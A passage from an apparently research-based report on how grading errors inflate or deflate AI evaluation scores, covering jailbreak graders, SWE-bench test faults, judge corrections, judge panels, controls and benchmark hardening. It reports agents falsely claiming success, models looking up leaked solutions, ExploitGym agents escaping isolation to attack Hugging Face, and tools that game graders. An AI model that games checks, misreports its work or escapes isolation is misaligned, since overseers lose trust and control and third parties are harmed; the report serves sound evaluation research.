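Timm and colleagues drew the 600 attempts in two groups, so they were not a random sample of the search. The first group had 400 attempts on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were often jailbroken, split about evenly between ones the grader had passed and ones it had failed. The second had 200 attempts drawn at random from those on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which were rarely jailbroken. All 246 real jailbreaks came from the first group, where the false positive rate was 3.9%. The second group's failed attempts were easy to grade, which lowered the overall rate to 2.3%.

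The false negative rate depends even more on the sampling. In the first group, about 97% of the attempts that the grader passed were real jailbreaks, and so were 28% of those it failed. If those shares held in a search of 1,000 attempts and the grader passed only 100, it would find 97 real jailbreaks and miss about 253, a false negative rate of 72%. If it passed 800, the rate would be about 7%. The published 23.6% therefore describes a sample split about evenly between passes and failures, and the rate in the full search could be much higher or lower.

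The 28% figure doesn't hold for every model either. None of the 198 attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that the grader marked as failures was a real jailbreak.

The labels were also less certain than the final rates suggest. At first there were 74 apparent false negatives, or 28.5%. Reviewers then did a blind second review of every disagreement between the grader and the labelers, and decided that 16 of the 74 were not jailbreaks. They did not recheck the cases where the grader and the labeler had agreed, so they would have missed any cases where both were wrong.

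#### Biology and the 75% bar

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal for a domain if it works on at least 75% of 72 requests. If the grader missed a third of real successes at random, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average and reach 75% only about 8% of the time. A weaker jailbreak, one that works on 80% of requests, would also be more likely to fail the first screen, which requires four successes out of eight. It would pass 71% of the time with this grader, compared with 99% with a perfect one.

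Random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology. Grading errors may have contributed, but developers may also have defended biology more heavily. An expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so the errors can't be spread as evenly as in the calculation. Reading the rejected biology responses from the strongest candidates would help separate the two explanations.

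Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't affect comparisons between models. The grader missed similar shares of real jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). The sample contained no real jailbreaks of the Claude and GPT models, so the grader's miss rate for them is unknown. The two models with the best results, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not in the validation sample. Their lead is probably real, given how rarely their predecessors were jailbroken, but the validation doesn't establish it.

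### Software tests that reject correct code

Deflation also affected SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

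OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. Faulty problems are more likely to end up in such a group, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that the task had not specified. One task asked for a program to read type hints in Python code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a correct solution with a different function name crashed the tests. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for features beyond those the task described. One task described a single fault in a mathematics function, but its tests covered three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed. The other seven problems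 had miscellaneous issues.

A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the tests might partly explain the slow progress.

But the leading models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Memory can cancel some of the deflation, so a model can outscore a better programmer because it remembers more.

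METR (2026) still assumed that the tests have no false negatives. It had software maintainers review AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified, and counted every fix that failed the tests as one the maintainers would also reject. METR called this assumption fairly reasonable. It may be for easier problems, but OpenAI's audit gives reason to doubt it for hard ones. If the tests rejected fixes that maintainers would accept, METR's estimate of acceptable fixes is too low.

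OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. According to VentureBeat, a separate audit by Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro trials it reviewed. Datacurve was promoting its own competing benchmark, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

### A wrong label that removed correct rules

A false negative can also come from the answer key. Wahi's software turned comments from human contract reviewers into labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If that text was missing, the software labeled the contract clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation.

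One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, but the software labeled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, and the judge, following the label, marked the report as a false alarm. The diagnosing model then treated the correct report as an error to fix. The loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the task.

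The underlying model had not lost any knowledge of tax law, but an evaluator who tested it with the final prompt could have concluded that it couldn't spot missing tax clauses. Comparing the judge's grades with the labels wouldn't have exposed the error, because they matched. Finding it required going back to the reviewer's original comment.

This is a single case from a field report, and Wahi doesn't measure how much the agent's performance fell. The order of events still matters for evaluators because the search turned a false negative that would have affected one case into a general instruction that could affect every contract with the same omission.

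### When another attempt helps

Stroebl and colleagues argue that false negatives matter less than false positives because one can keep sampling until the grader accepts a correct answer. They note that a grader might reject every correct solution, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

The argument works if each correct answer has its own independent chance of rejection. Suppose a model solves a task on 10% of attempts and the grader rejects half of its correct solutions. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of being correct and accepted. The evaluator can still detect the capability, but needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of an accepted success, about twice the 29 needed with a perfect grader.

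Suppose the grader rejects every correct solution on half of the tasks and none on the rest. Its average false negative rate is still 50%, but the score will stop at 50% no matter how many attempts the evaluator makes. False positives, by contrast, inflate scores from repeated attempts most when they are spread evenly across tasks.

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write grading programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, both valid and invalid. Depending on the model, the programs accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions but rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. In the records for nine of the models, 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task.

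GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to check how an agent handled a customer who wanted to close a credit card. The program's list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used the lookup, so the program failed them all. Astra's own tests had also left out the lookup, and Astra submitted the program without confirming that any complete, valid solution would pass.

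Language models wrote these grading programs, so the percentages don't describe tests written by people. But human-written tests can have the same fault, as the `get_annotation` case shows. In that case, more sampling helps only if the model happens to guess the name. OpenAI selected problems that o3 had not *consistently* solved, so some of the 82 may still be solvable with repeated attempts, but the audit doesn't include a count.

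In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured how strongly grading errors cluster in mathematics. A small Qwen model answered each of 24,998 questions eight times, and rule-based graders marked the answers. The correlation between errors on the same question was 0.53. Using a standard formula for clustered samples, Xin calculates that eight answers to the same question give about as much information about the average error rate as 1.7 independent answers (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)).

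That correlation shows that an average error rate is a poor guide to the results of repeated attempts, but it doesn't measure how often a ninth attempt would get a rejected answer accepted. It covers both kinds of grading error, and some of it may come from differences in difficulty between questions. Clustering was strong for answers with square roots or intervals and close to zero for answers with units.

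Changing the prompt can help when repeating it doesn't. A grader may expect 448/15625 and reject the equal decimal 0.028672. If the model always writes decimals, more samples won't help, but telling it to use fractions will, and the higher score will be closer to the model's real ability. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found a more extreme case in training, where a grader rejected every answer in English and a Qwen model's scores recovered after it learned to answer in Chinese. If a grader rejects every answer in a subject, no change of format can help, so training can't improve performance there and an evaluator's search can't raise the score.

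### Errors that cancel in the average

False positives and false negatives can partly cancel, as they did for the JailbreakBench grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports the errors two graders made on 500 math answers. A rule-based grader failed 52 correct answers and passed no wrong ones, which lowered the score by 10.4 percentage points. An LLM judge failed 81 correct answers and passed 168 wrong ones. On net, this raised the score by 17.4 points, although about half of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

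Grading errors that cancel out are more dangerous when an evaluator has to choose a scaffold. In the invented example below, each scaffold attempts the same 100 tasks. Scaffold A writes polished reports that the grader tends to score highly, and scaffold B often solves tasks in ways the grader marks as wrong.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 30 | 50 | 40 |
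| Successes the grader misses | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Failures the grader passes | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Reported successes | 42 | 38 | 40 |

Across both scaffolds, the grader's average score is exactly right, and an audit of all 200 attempts would find equal numbers of false passes and false failures. But the evaluator will keep scaffold A and report 42%, which is 12 points above A's true score and 8 points below the model's true score with B. Correcting both scores with the grader's average error rates would still leave A ahead, because the error rates differ between the scaffolds.

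Checking only the runs marked as passes would make the estimate worse. An expert who read A's 42 passes would remove the 14 false ones and report 28%, although the model achieves 50% with B. To find the missing capability, the expert would have to read the failed runs of B, the scaffold with the lower graded score.

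## Measuring inflation with second graders, human audits and judge panels

Gao and colleagues used a gold grader that could mark thousands of outputs. In a safety evaluation, the gold grader is often an expert who has time for only a few hundred, so the evaluator has to decide which outputs the expert should read and what conclusions a small sample can support.

### Plotting the gap as the search grows

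Suppose an evaluator searches over prompts and records the leading prompt after 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates. They then run those four prompts on tasks that the search never used, and both the judge and the gold grader mark the new answers. The evaluator plots both scores against the number of candidates tried, along with the judge's scores on the original tasks. As before, the drop in the judge's score from the original tasks to the new ones is mostly due to luck, and the remaining gap between the judge's score and the gold score is due to grading error.

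A search over samples doesn't produce a winning prompt to test, so the evaluator has to repeat the selection on new tasks. They draw n answers to each task, have the judge pick one, and give that answer to the gold grader. If the gold grader marked random answers instead, the plot would show the judge's errors on ordinary output rather than on the answers it picks.

| As the search budget grows | Likely explanation |
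|---|---|
| Both scores rise and the gap stays the same | The outputs are improving, and the judge's error was there before the search |
| Both scores rise and the gap widens | The outputs are improving, but by less than the judge's score suggests |
| The judge's score rises and the gold score stays flat | More search is adding only grading errors |
| The judge's score rises and the gold score falls | Overoptimization, so a smaller budget would give better outputs |
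| The gold score rises and the judge's score stays flat | The judge has reached the top of its scale or is rejecting some of the improvement |
| The gold score is above the judge's score throughout | Deflation, because the judge misses more successes than it passes failures |

A small gap is reassuring only if the gold grader doesn't share the judge's mistakes. The plot also needs a fair number of gold marks. Suppose that at one budget the judge wrongly passes 15% of the outputs and wrongly fails 5%, so the inflation is 10 percentage points. With 100 outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points, and with 400 it is about 4. An evaluator with 100 gold marks at each budget could detect a rise in inflation from 10 points to 30, but probably not from 10 to 15.

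If an evaluator uses the plot to choose a search budget, the gold grader becomes part of the search, and the score it gives at the chosen budget may be high partly by luck. The evaluator then needs new gold marks for the score they report.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

If an evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It rearranges the earlier formula for the expected attack success rate:

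true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

Suppose the judge passes 40% of the outputs from the winning prompt and has a false negative rate of 10%. Before the search, the evaluator measured the judge's false positive rate on ordinary answers as 5%. An expert then reads the outputs that the search selected and finds that the judge passes 30% of the wrong ones.

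| | Error rates from before the search | Error rates on the selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| Estimated true success rate | 41% | 17% |
| Share of passes that are false | 7% | 63% |

With the old error rates, the correction makes an inflated score look slightly too low. The last row shows that auditing the winning prompt's passes could easily have prevented this. An expert who read 20 of them would expect to find about 12 false ones, instead of one or two.

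Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the new outputs have a different share of successes than the outputs used to measure the judge's errors. But they assume that the error rates stay the same, because evaluators normally use the same judge and instructions throughout. They also mention that an answer's length or style can influence the verdict. A search over prompts can change length and style without changing the judge, so the evaluator has to measure the error rates again on the outputs that the search selected.

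Researchers sometimes have to make this assumption without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used the correction to estimate how many of 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The error rates came from 164 labeled pairs, none of which had items from two human reviewers. The researchers still applied the rates to pairs from two humans, calling the assumption plausible but untested.

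#### A correction that reversed a comparison

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly borrowed error rates can mislead. It compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

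| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The correction with shared error rates was further from the truth than the raw scores, and its interval excluded the true value. The cause is the formula's denominator, Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures equally often. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about 11 times as large.

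Fiedler recommends measuring this index separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be due to chance. Even if it could, shared rates can still mislead. In mathematics, the indexes were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that chance could explain, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

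The two systems here are different models, but two prompts or scaffolds can differ in the same way, as in the earlier example of the scaffold that wrote polished reports.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

PPI++, the last method in the table, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. The evaluator draws a random sample of outputs for an expert to mark and has the judge mark all of them. The estimate is

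expert's pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample).

Suppose the expert passes 20 of 100 sampled outputs, while the judge passes 45% of the sample and 40% of all outputs. The sample seems to contain slightly more good-looking answers than the rest, so the estimate should be a little below 20%, by an amount that depends on the weight λ. For a good judge, λ is near 1, which gives an estimate of about 15%. With a λ of 0.35, the estimate is about 18%. If the judge's verdicts are useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate is the expert's pass rate of 20%.

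Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found this method more efficient than the 1978 correction. In the biology test, it was the only method to identify the better model, but it overstated that model's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

Lee and colleagues argue that a related method gives biased results when the labeled sample and the test outputs contain different shares of successes. An evaluator auditing a search can avoid this bias by labeling a random sample of the winning prompt's outputs. Reusing labels from earlier prompts would reintroduce it.

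The two cases from the previous table show how much the judge contributes when it marks 1,000 outputs and an expert marks a random 150 of them. The margins of error are approximate 95% margins, in percentage points.

| Method | Judge's false positive rate is 5% | Judge's false positive rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's 150 labels alone | ±8 | ±6 |
| 1978 correction | ±6 | ±13 |
| PPI++ | ±5 | ±5 |

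When the judge is poor, using human labels alone works better than correcting the judge's score with the 1978 formula. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction does better, assuming the judge can mark unlimited outputs. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, and the true success rate must not be too close to 0% or 100%.

None of the seven judges tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Dangerous tasks are likely to be hard to judge and to have low success rates, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that adding a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed.

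### How many outputs to audit

Suppose an expert reads 100 randomly chosen passes from the winning prompt and finds no false ones. If 3% of all the passes were false, the chance of this result would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the passes are false. Claiming fewer than 1% would require the expert to read 299 passes without finding a false one, and claiming fewer than 0.1% would require about 3,000.

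This limit applies to the share of passes that are false, which can be very different from the false positive rate. If a judge never fails a real success and passes 40% of outputs, the clean audit implies a false positive rate below about 2%. If the same judge passes 95% of outputs, there are so few failures that the audit is consistent with a false positive rate of 36%. An evaluator who then moved to harder tasks could get many false passes.

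The calculation also assumes that the expert would recognize every false pass. If the expert catches only 80% of them, the limit rises from 3% to 3.7%. Errors that cluster by task raise it much more. If the 100 passes come from ten tasks and the judge is either always right or always wrong on a task, the audit has effectively checked only ten cases, and the limit is 26%.

Failed outputs need an audit too, since the correction depends on both error rates. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the expert's time. When the judge is fairly accurate, the best ratio of real failures to real successes in the labeled set is roughly

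(1 / reported rate − 1) × √(false positive rate / false negative rate).

If the judge passes 10% of outputs and its two error rates are equal, the expert should label about nine real failures for each real success. Most outputs on such a test are failures, so a small mistake in measuring the false positive rate has a large effect on the estimate. The evaluator can't know the true labels in advance, but a small pilot sample gives a rough idea of which outputs the expert should label.

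An audit applies only to the search that produced the audited outputs. If the evaluator fixes the judge and searches again, the new winner may exploit a different flaw, so the expert has to read a new sample.

### Judge panels

A panel of several LLM judges costs less than an expert, and averaging their scores removes some of their errors. Afrin and Shihab show how much depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

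σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

Five judges cut the variance to a fifth if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but they do no better than one judge if their errors are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1). Dividing σ² by the panel's variance gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), the same formula Xin applied to repeated answers.

Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. The standard deviation of the five-judge panel's error is only 18% lower than a single judge's. If the errors are normally distributed, the square-root-log ceiling on search error also falls by 18%.

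Real panels have similar problems. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51, about 5% of the total. With independent errors, fewer than one such unanimous miss would be expected. If the nine chose the same wrong label each time, about 15% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong.

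Afrin and Shihab audited panels of reward models during best-of-n searches. In one audit, a panel of four models from three families was worth only about 1.5 independent judges. The panel picked the best of 32 answers from each of two small language models, and another reward model served as the gold grader. Compared with a single judge, the panel overstated the quality of its choices by 33% less for one language model and 46% less for the other, but the quality gap between its choices and the best available answers shrank by only 10% and 16%. The audit tested just one panel of four, so some of the difference may come from which judges were in it.

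A better-controlled audit used five reward models as judges on school mathematics problems, tried every combination of them, and checked their choices against the correct answers. On average, the full panel was 2.8 percentage points more likely than a single judge to choose a correct answer (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). Its scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. But it chose a correct answer for only 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32 candidates. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including one that accounted for the judges' correlated errors, did not clearly beat a simple average.

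The model that wrote those answers was tiny and solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current models. An evaluator who builds a panel should measure how correlated its judges' errors are on outputs from their own search. They should also test the panel on choosing among answers to the same question, since Landesberg found that a judge can agree with reference scores overall and still choose poorly among candidates.

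### Errors that every judge shares

The invented panels below show why a panel's scores can be wrong even when its judges agree. Each panel has five judges who mark out of 100, and the figures are standard deviations in points.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Error shared by all five judges | 8 | 2 |
| Each judge's own error | 2 | 8 |
| Disagreement with the panel's average | 1.8 | 7.2 |
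| Error of the panel's average | 8.0 | 4.1 |

Panel B's judges disagree four times as much as Panel A's, but their average is about twice as accurate. Averaging reduces the errors that make judges disagree, but not the error they share. An evaluator who discarded answers on which the judges disagreed would still keep the answers that they all get wrong in the same way.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can solve this problem. Suppose all five judges add 10 points to any answer with a confident tone. Their scores would be exactly the same if a confident tone really made answers 10 points better, so the evaluator cannot determine from the scores alone which is true. The evaluator needs either an outside check, such as an expert, an exact test or a laboratory result, or a justified assumption about how the judges' errors arise.

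A second LLM judge is a weak check on inflation, even when the evaluator keeps it out of the search. Suppose its errors have the same spread as the first judge's and correlate with them at 0.6. If the search finds an answer that the first judge overrates by 10 points, the second will overrate it by about 6 on average. The gap between their scores will be about 4 points, so the evaluator will miss more than half of the inflation.

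An anchor's random errors cause the opposite problem. When an evaluator subtracts a noisy anchor's score from each judge's score, the anchor's error enters every difference and looks like an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two anchors to remove this effect. For each anchor, the evaluator subtracts the anchor's score from the panel's average score on each answer, then subtracts the average difference for that question. The evaluator then multiplies the two results for each answer and averages the products. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, they cancel, leaving the variance of the panel's error.

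In simulated data, the true variance was 0.625. As one anchor became noisier, the estimate based on it alone rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. But the simulated anchors were independent by design, and Afrin and Shihab did not validate the method on real judges.

They compared two possible anchors, reward models built on Llama and Mistral. The anchors' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. At least one of them must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended questions. Even agreement wouldn't have proved that both were good. If the panel and both anchors overrate confident answers by the same amount, subtraction removes the shared error and the method can't detect it. An expert and an exact test are more likely to have independent errors than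 two language models are.

### A rubric designed to reduce false passes

Some researchers try to improve the judge instead of correcting its score afterwards. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, wanted a judge that would give less credit to agents that write as if they had succeeded. In one of their airline tasks, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount was wrong, but the agent told the customer the flight was booked, and a judge with a general rubric passed the run.

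Quinn and colleagues' method searches for a better rubric. The judge grades customer-service runs whose true outcomes are known from the final state of a database. A model then reads the runs that the judge got wrong and rewrites the rubric to describe visible evidence of success or failure. The search keeps the rubric that gives verdicts closest to the true outcomes on 26 validation runs. Quinn and colleagues tested the method on 62 new runs, with Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the judge. Their main measure is the false-pass rate, the share of failed runs that the judge passes.

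| | General rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that the judge passed (of 52) | 9 (17.3%) | 6 (11.5%) |
| Successful runs that it missed (of 10) | 8 | 8 |
| Total runs passed | 11 | 8 |

The new rubric produced three fewer false passes, a reduction of a third rather than the "roughly half" stated in the abstract. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same rubric by chance a quarter of the time. On a set of shopping tasks, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failed runs.

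Both judges are also too weak to measure an agent's success rate. With the new rubric, the judge passed 13% of the runs, close to the true rate of 16%, but only two of its eight passes were correct. It passed 20% of successes and 11.5% of failures, which gives a Youden's index of about 0.09, as low as the index that ruined the correction in the biology test.

Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more than false failures, because a wrongly failed run "merely costs a retry". That may be true for a company choosing an agent to deploy, but false failures matter at least as much in a dangerous-capability test.

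The rubric search also shows the effect of luck. Agreement with the true outcomes rose by 11.5 percentage points on the validation runs, but the new rubric led the general one by only 4.8 points on the test runs. Because the search used true outcomes, it couldn't gain by exploiting another judge's mistakes, but it could still favor a rubric that happened to suit the 26 validation runs.

The study doesn't test whether the new rubric stays accurate when someone searches for prompts that score well under it. The rubric's lower false-pass rate comes from runs that nobody had selected for high scores. An evaluator could test this by running the same prompt search once with each rubric and comparing how the gap between the judge's score and the database result changes as the search budget grows.

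### When experts disagree or cannot check the task

Every method in this section needs someone or something that can recognize a real success. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders either agree or follow a set procedure to resolve disagreements, and treat the resulting labels as correct. Experts assessing a plan for a cyberattack or a laboratory procedure may not agree as readily.

When experts may disagree about which outputs pass, the evaluator can have two of them mark the same outputs separately and report a range. Suppose one expert passes 30 of 100 selected outputs and the other passes 22. Both pass 18 of the same outputs, so 34 outputs pass with at least one expert. If the judge passes 40, its score is too high by either expert's standard. If it passes 28, the evaluator can't say whether the score is inflated. Discussion may settle cases where one expert overlooked a mistake.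 If the experts disagree about what should count as success, the evaluator has to clarify the task before measuring anything.

An expert's errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are successes, and an expert recognizes 90% of them but also passes 2% of the failures. The expert will pass about 38 outputs, more than half of them failures. If the evaluator treats these labels as the truth, even a perfect judge will seem to miss more than half of the successes. A second expert should therefore recheck the passes without seeing the first expert's verdicts.

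Sometimes nobody can check the complete task. An evaluator can't have someone make a pathogen to find out whether the instructions work, and experts may not be able to follow work beyond their ability. Evaluators can still have individual steps checked, or measure the judge's error rates on harmless tasks with known results. But correct steps don't guarantee that the whole procedure works, and using those error rates assumes that the judge is wrong equally often on dangerous tasks.

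Without that assumption, the evaluator can report only a range. Suppose the judge passes 40% of outputs and misses at most 10% of real successes, but nobody knows its false positive rate. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 0%, if every pass is a false positive, to 44%, if none is and the judge misses the full 10%. The upper end may be enough to justify safeguards, but it depends on the false negative rate, which is just as hard to measure when experts can't recognize good work. If the judge misses half of the successes, the true rate could be as high as 80%. Adding more judges wouldn't narrow the range, even if they all agreed, because they could be making the same mistake.

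## Exposing false successes with controls and transcript review

An evaluator can measure some grading errors without an expert by running controls, which are cases where the correct score must be zero and any pass is an error. A control can be an agent that does nothing, a model that lacks the skill, or a task that no honest agent can pass. To find out how many false passes the search adds, the evaluator runs the control through the same search as the real model, with the same budget, and compares the result with a single plain attempt by the control.

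Suppose an LLM judge wrongly passes 5% of failures at random, and the evaluator tries 100 prompts on 50 tasks with a model that can't do any of them. An average prompt will get two or three passes, but the best will get about seven, or 14%. If that score was luck, it will fall to about 5% on new tasks. If it stays near 14%, the evaluator has found a weakness in the judge.

Subtracting the control's score from the real model's would correct too much, because false passes can occur only on tasks that the model fails. Suppose that on new tasks the control's winning prompt scores 20% and the real model's scores 62%. If the judge passes 20% of the real model's failures too, and never fails a success, the 1978 correction gives a true rate of

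(0.62 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.525,

or about 53%, not 42%. Even 53% may be too low. A search on a control can gain only from grading errors, while a search with a capable model can also gain from better work, so the control's winner may exploit the judge more than the real winner does. The evaluator can check this by running the real winner on impossible tasks as well.

### What each control misses

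| Control | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that does nothing | Default scores, tests that pass before any work, judges that pass blanks | Errors that depend on what an agent writes or does |
| A model that lacks the skill | Judges that pass fluent wrong answers, tests with gaps | Exploits that only a stronger model can find |
| An impossible task | Leaked answers, tampering, false claims of success | Errors that arise only on solvable tasks |

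The do-nothing agent is the easiest control to run. No prompt can change its output, so it exposes only faults that exist before the search starts. A constant irrelevant reply is a more demanding control because the evaluator can search over its wording, as the null-model researchers did.

Whether a weak model makes a good control depends on the flaw. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test records for cheating and found that only o3 and GPT-5 had succeeded on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, by looking up published solutions. A control run with an older model would have missed that leak. On CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a specific software vulnerability, the older GPT-4o got credit for knocking a server offline by another method, so a weak control could have exposed that flaw.

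It can also be hard to know that a model lacks a skill, since its earlier failures may have come from poor prompting. If the control passes a task, someone has to read the output to find out whether the grader was wrong or the model was better than expected.

Impossible tasks avoid this problem. An evaluator could ask for a password that the test system doesn't contain, or change a coding task so that the only way to pass the tests is to cheat. Wahi's faulty answer key created such a case by accident. But an impossible task gives an agent more reason to cheat than a solvable task does, so its pass rate may overstate how often agents cheat on the real test.

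Impossible tasks can also be dangerous. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI's July 2026 run of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the required way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated began to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An evaluator who uses impossible tasks on purpose therefore needs strong isolation and someone watching the runs.

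The incident also shows why a score of zero on an impossible task doesn't prove that the grader is sound. The agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. According to METR, submitting those answers would have earned full marks, but the agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

### Attacking a grader before using it

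Controls reveal only the errors that happen to occur. To find more, an evaluator can have a model deliberately attack the grader before the real test.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that uses a coding agent to find and exploit flaws in benchmarks. The coding agent studies how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, then looks for eight classes of flaw, such as answers that the tested agent can reach or a grader that shares that agent's workspace. It then writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The program must start the benchmark in the normal way and can use only the information and actions available to a tested model.

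BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and one benchmark-wide flaw was enough to break nearly every task.

These scores come from attackers that had read the grader's code. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested attackers without access to it. They told three leading models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. An LLM judge then removed runs that had solved the task honestly, which left 3,632 of the 4,848 passing runs. At least one model had cheated successfully on 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found none that had been wrongly flagged.

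The 16% is uncertain. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the same numbers of passing and cheating runs but counts 409 of 1,860 tasks as exploitable, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. The whole increase is in Terminal-Bench and related benchmarks, which share some tasks, so the two papers may have counted duplicates differently.

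These percentages don't measure how often an evaluator's search would find a false pass, because the models had instructions to cheat, which most evaluators don't give. A prompt search might never find some of these exploits, but it could find errors that a model looking for deliberate shortcuts would overlook, such as a judge's preference for confident answers.

#### Attack, repair and check

Zhong and colleagues used the attacks to repair the graders. Their method repeats three steps:

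1. Attack: a model that can read the grader's code tries to pass without solving the task.
2. Repair: a second model changes the grader to block the attack.
3. Check: a solver tries to pass the repaired grader honestly. If it fails, the software undoes the repair.

The check stops the repair model from rejecting everything just to block attacks. The system also shares repairs among tasks that use the same scoring code.

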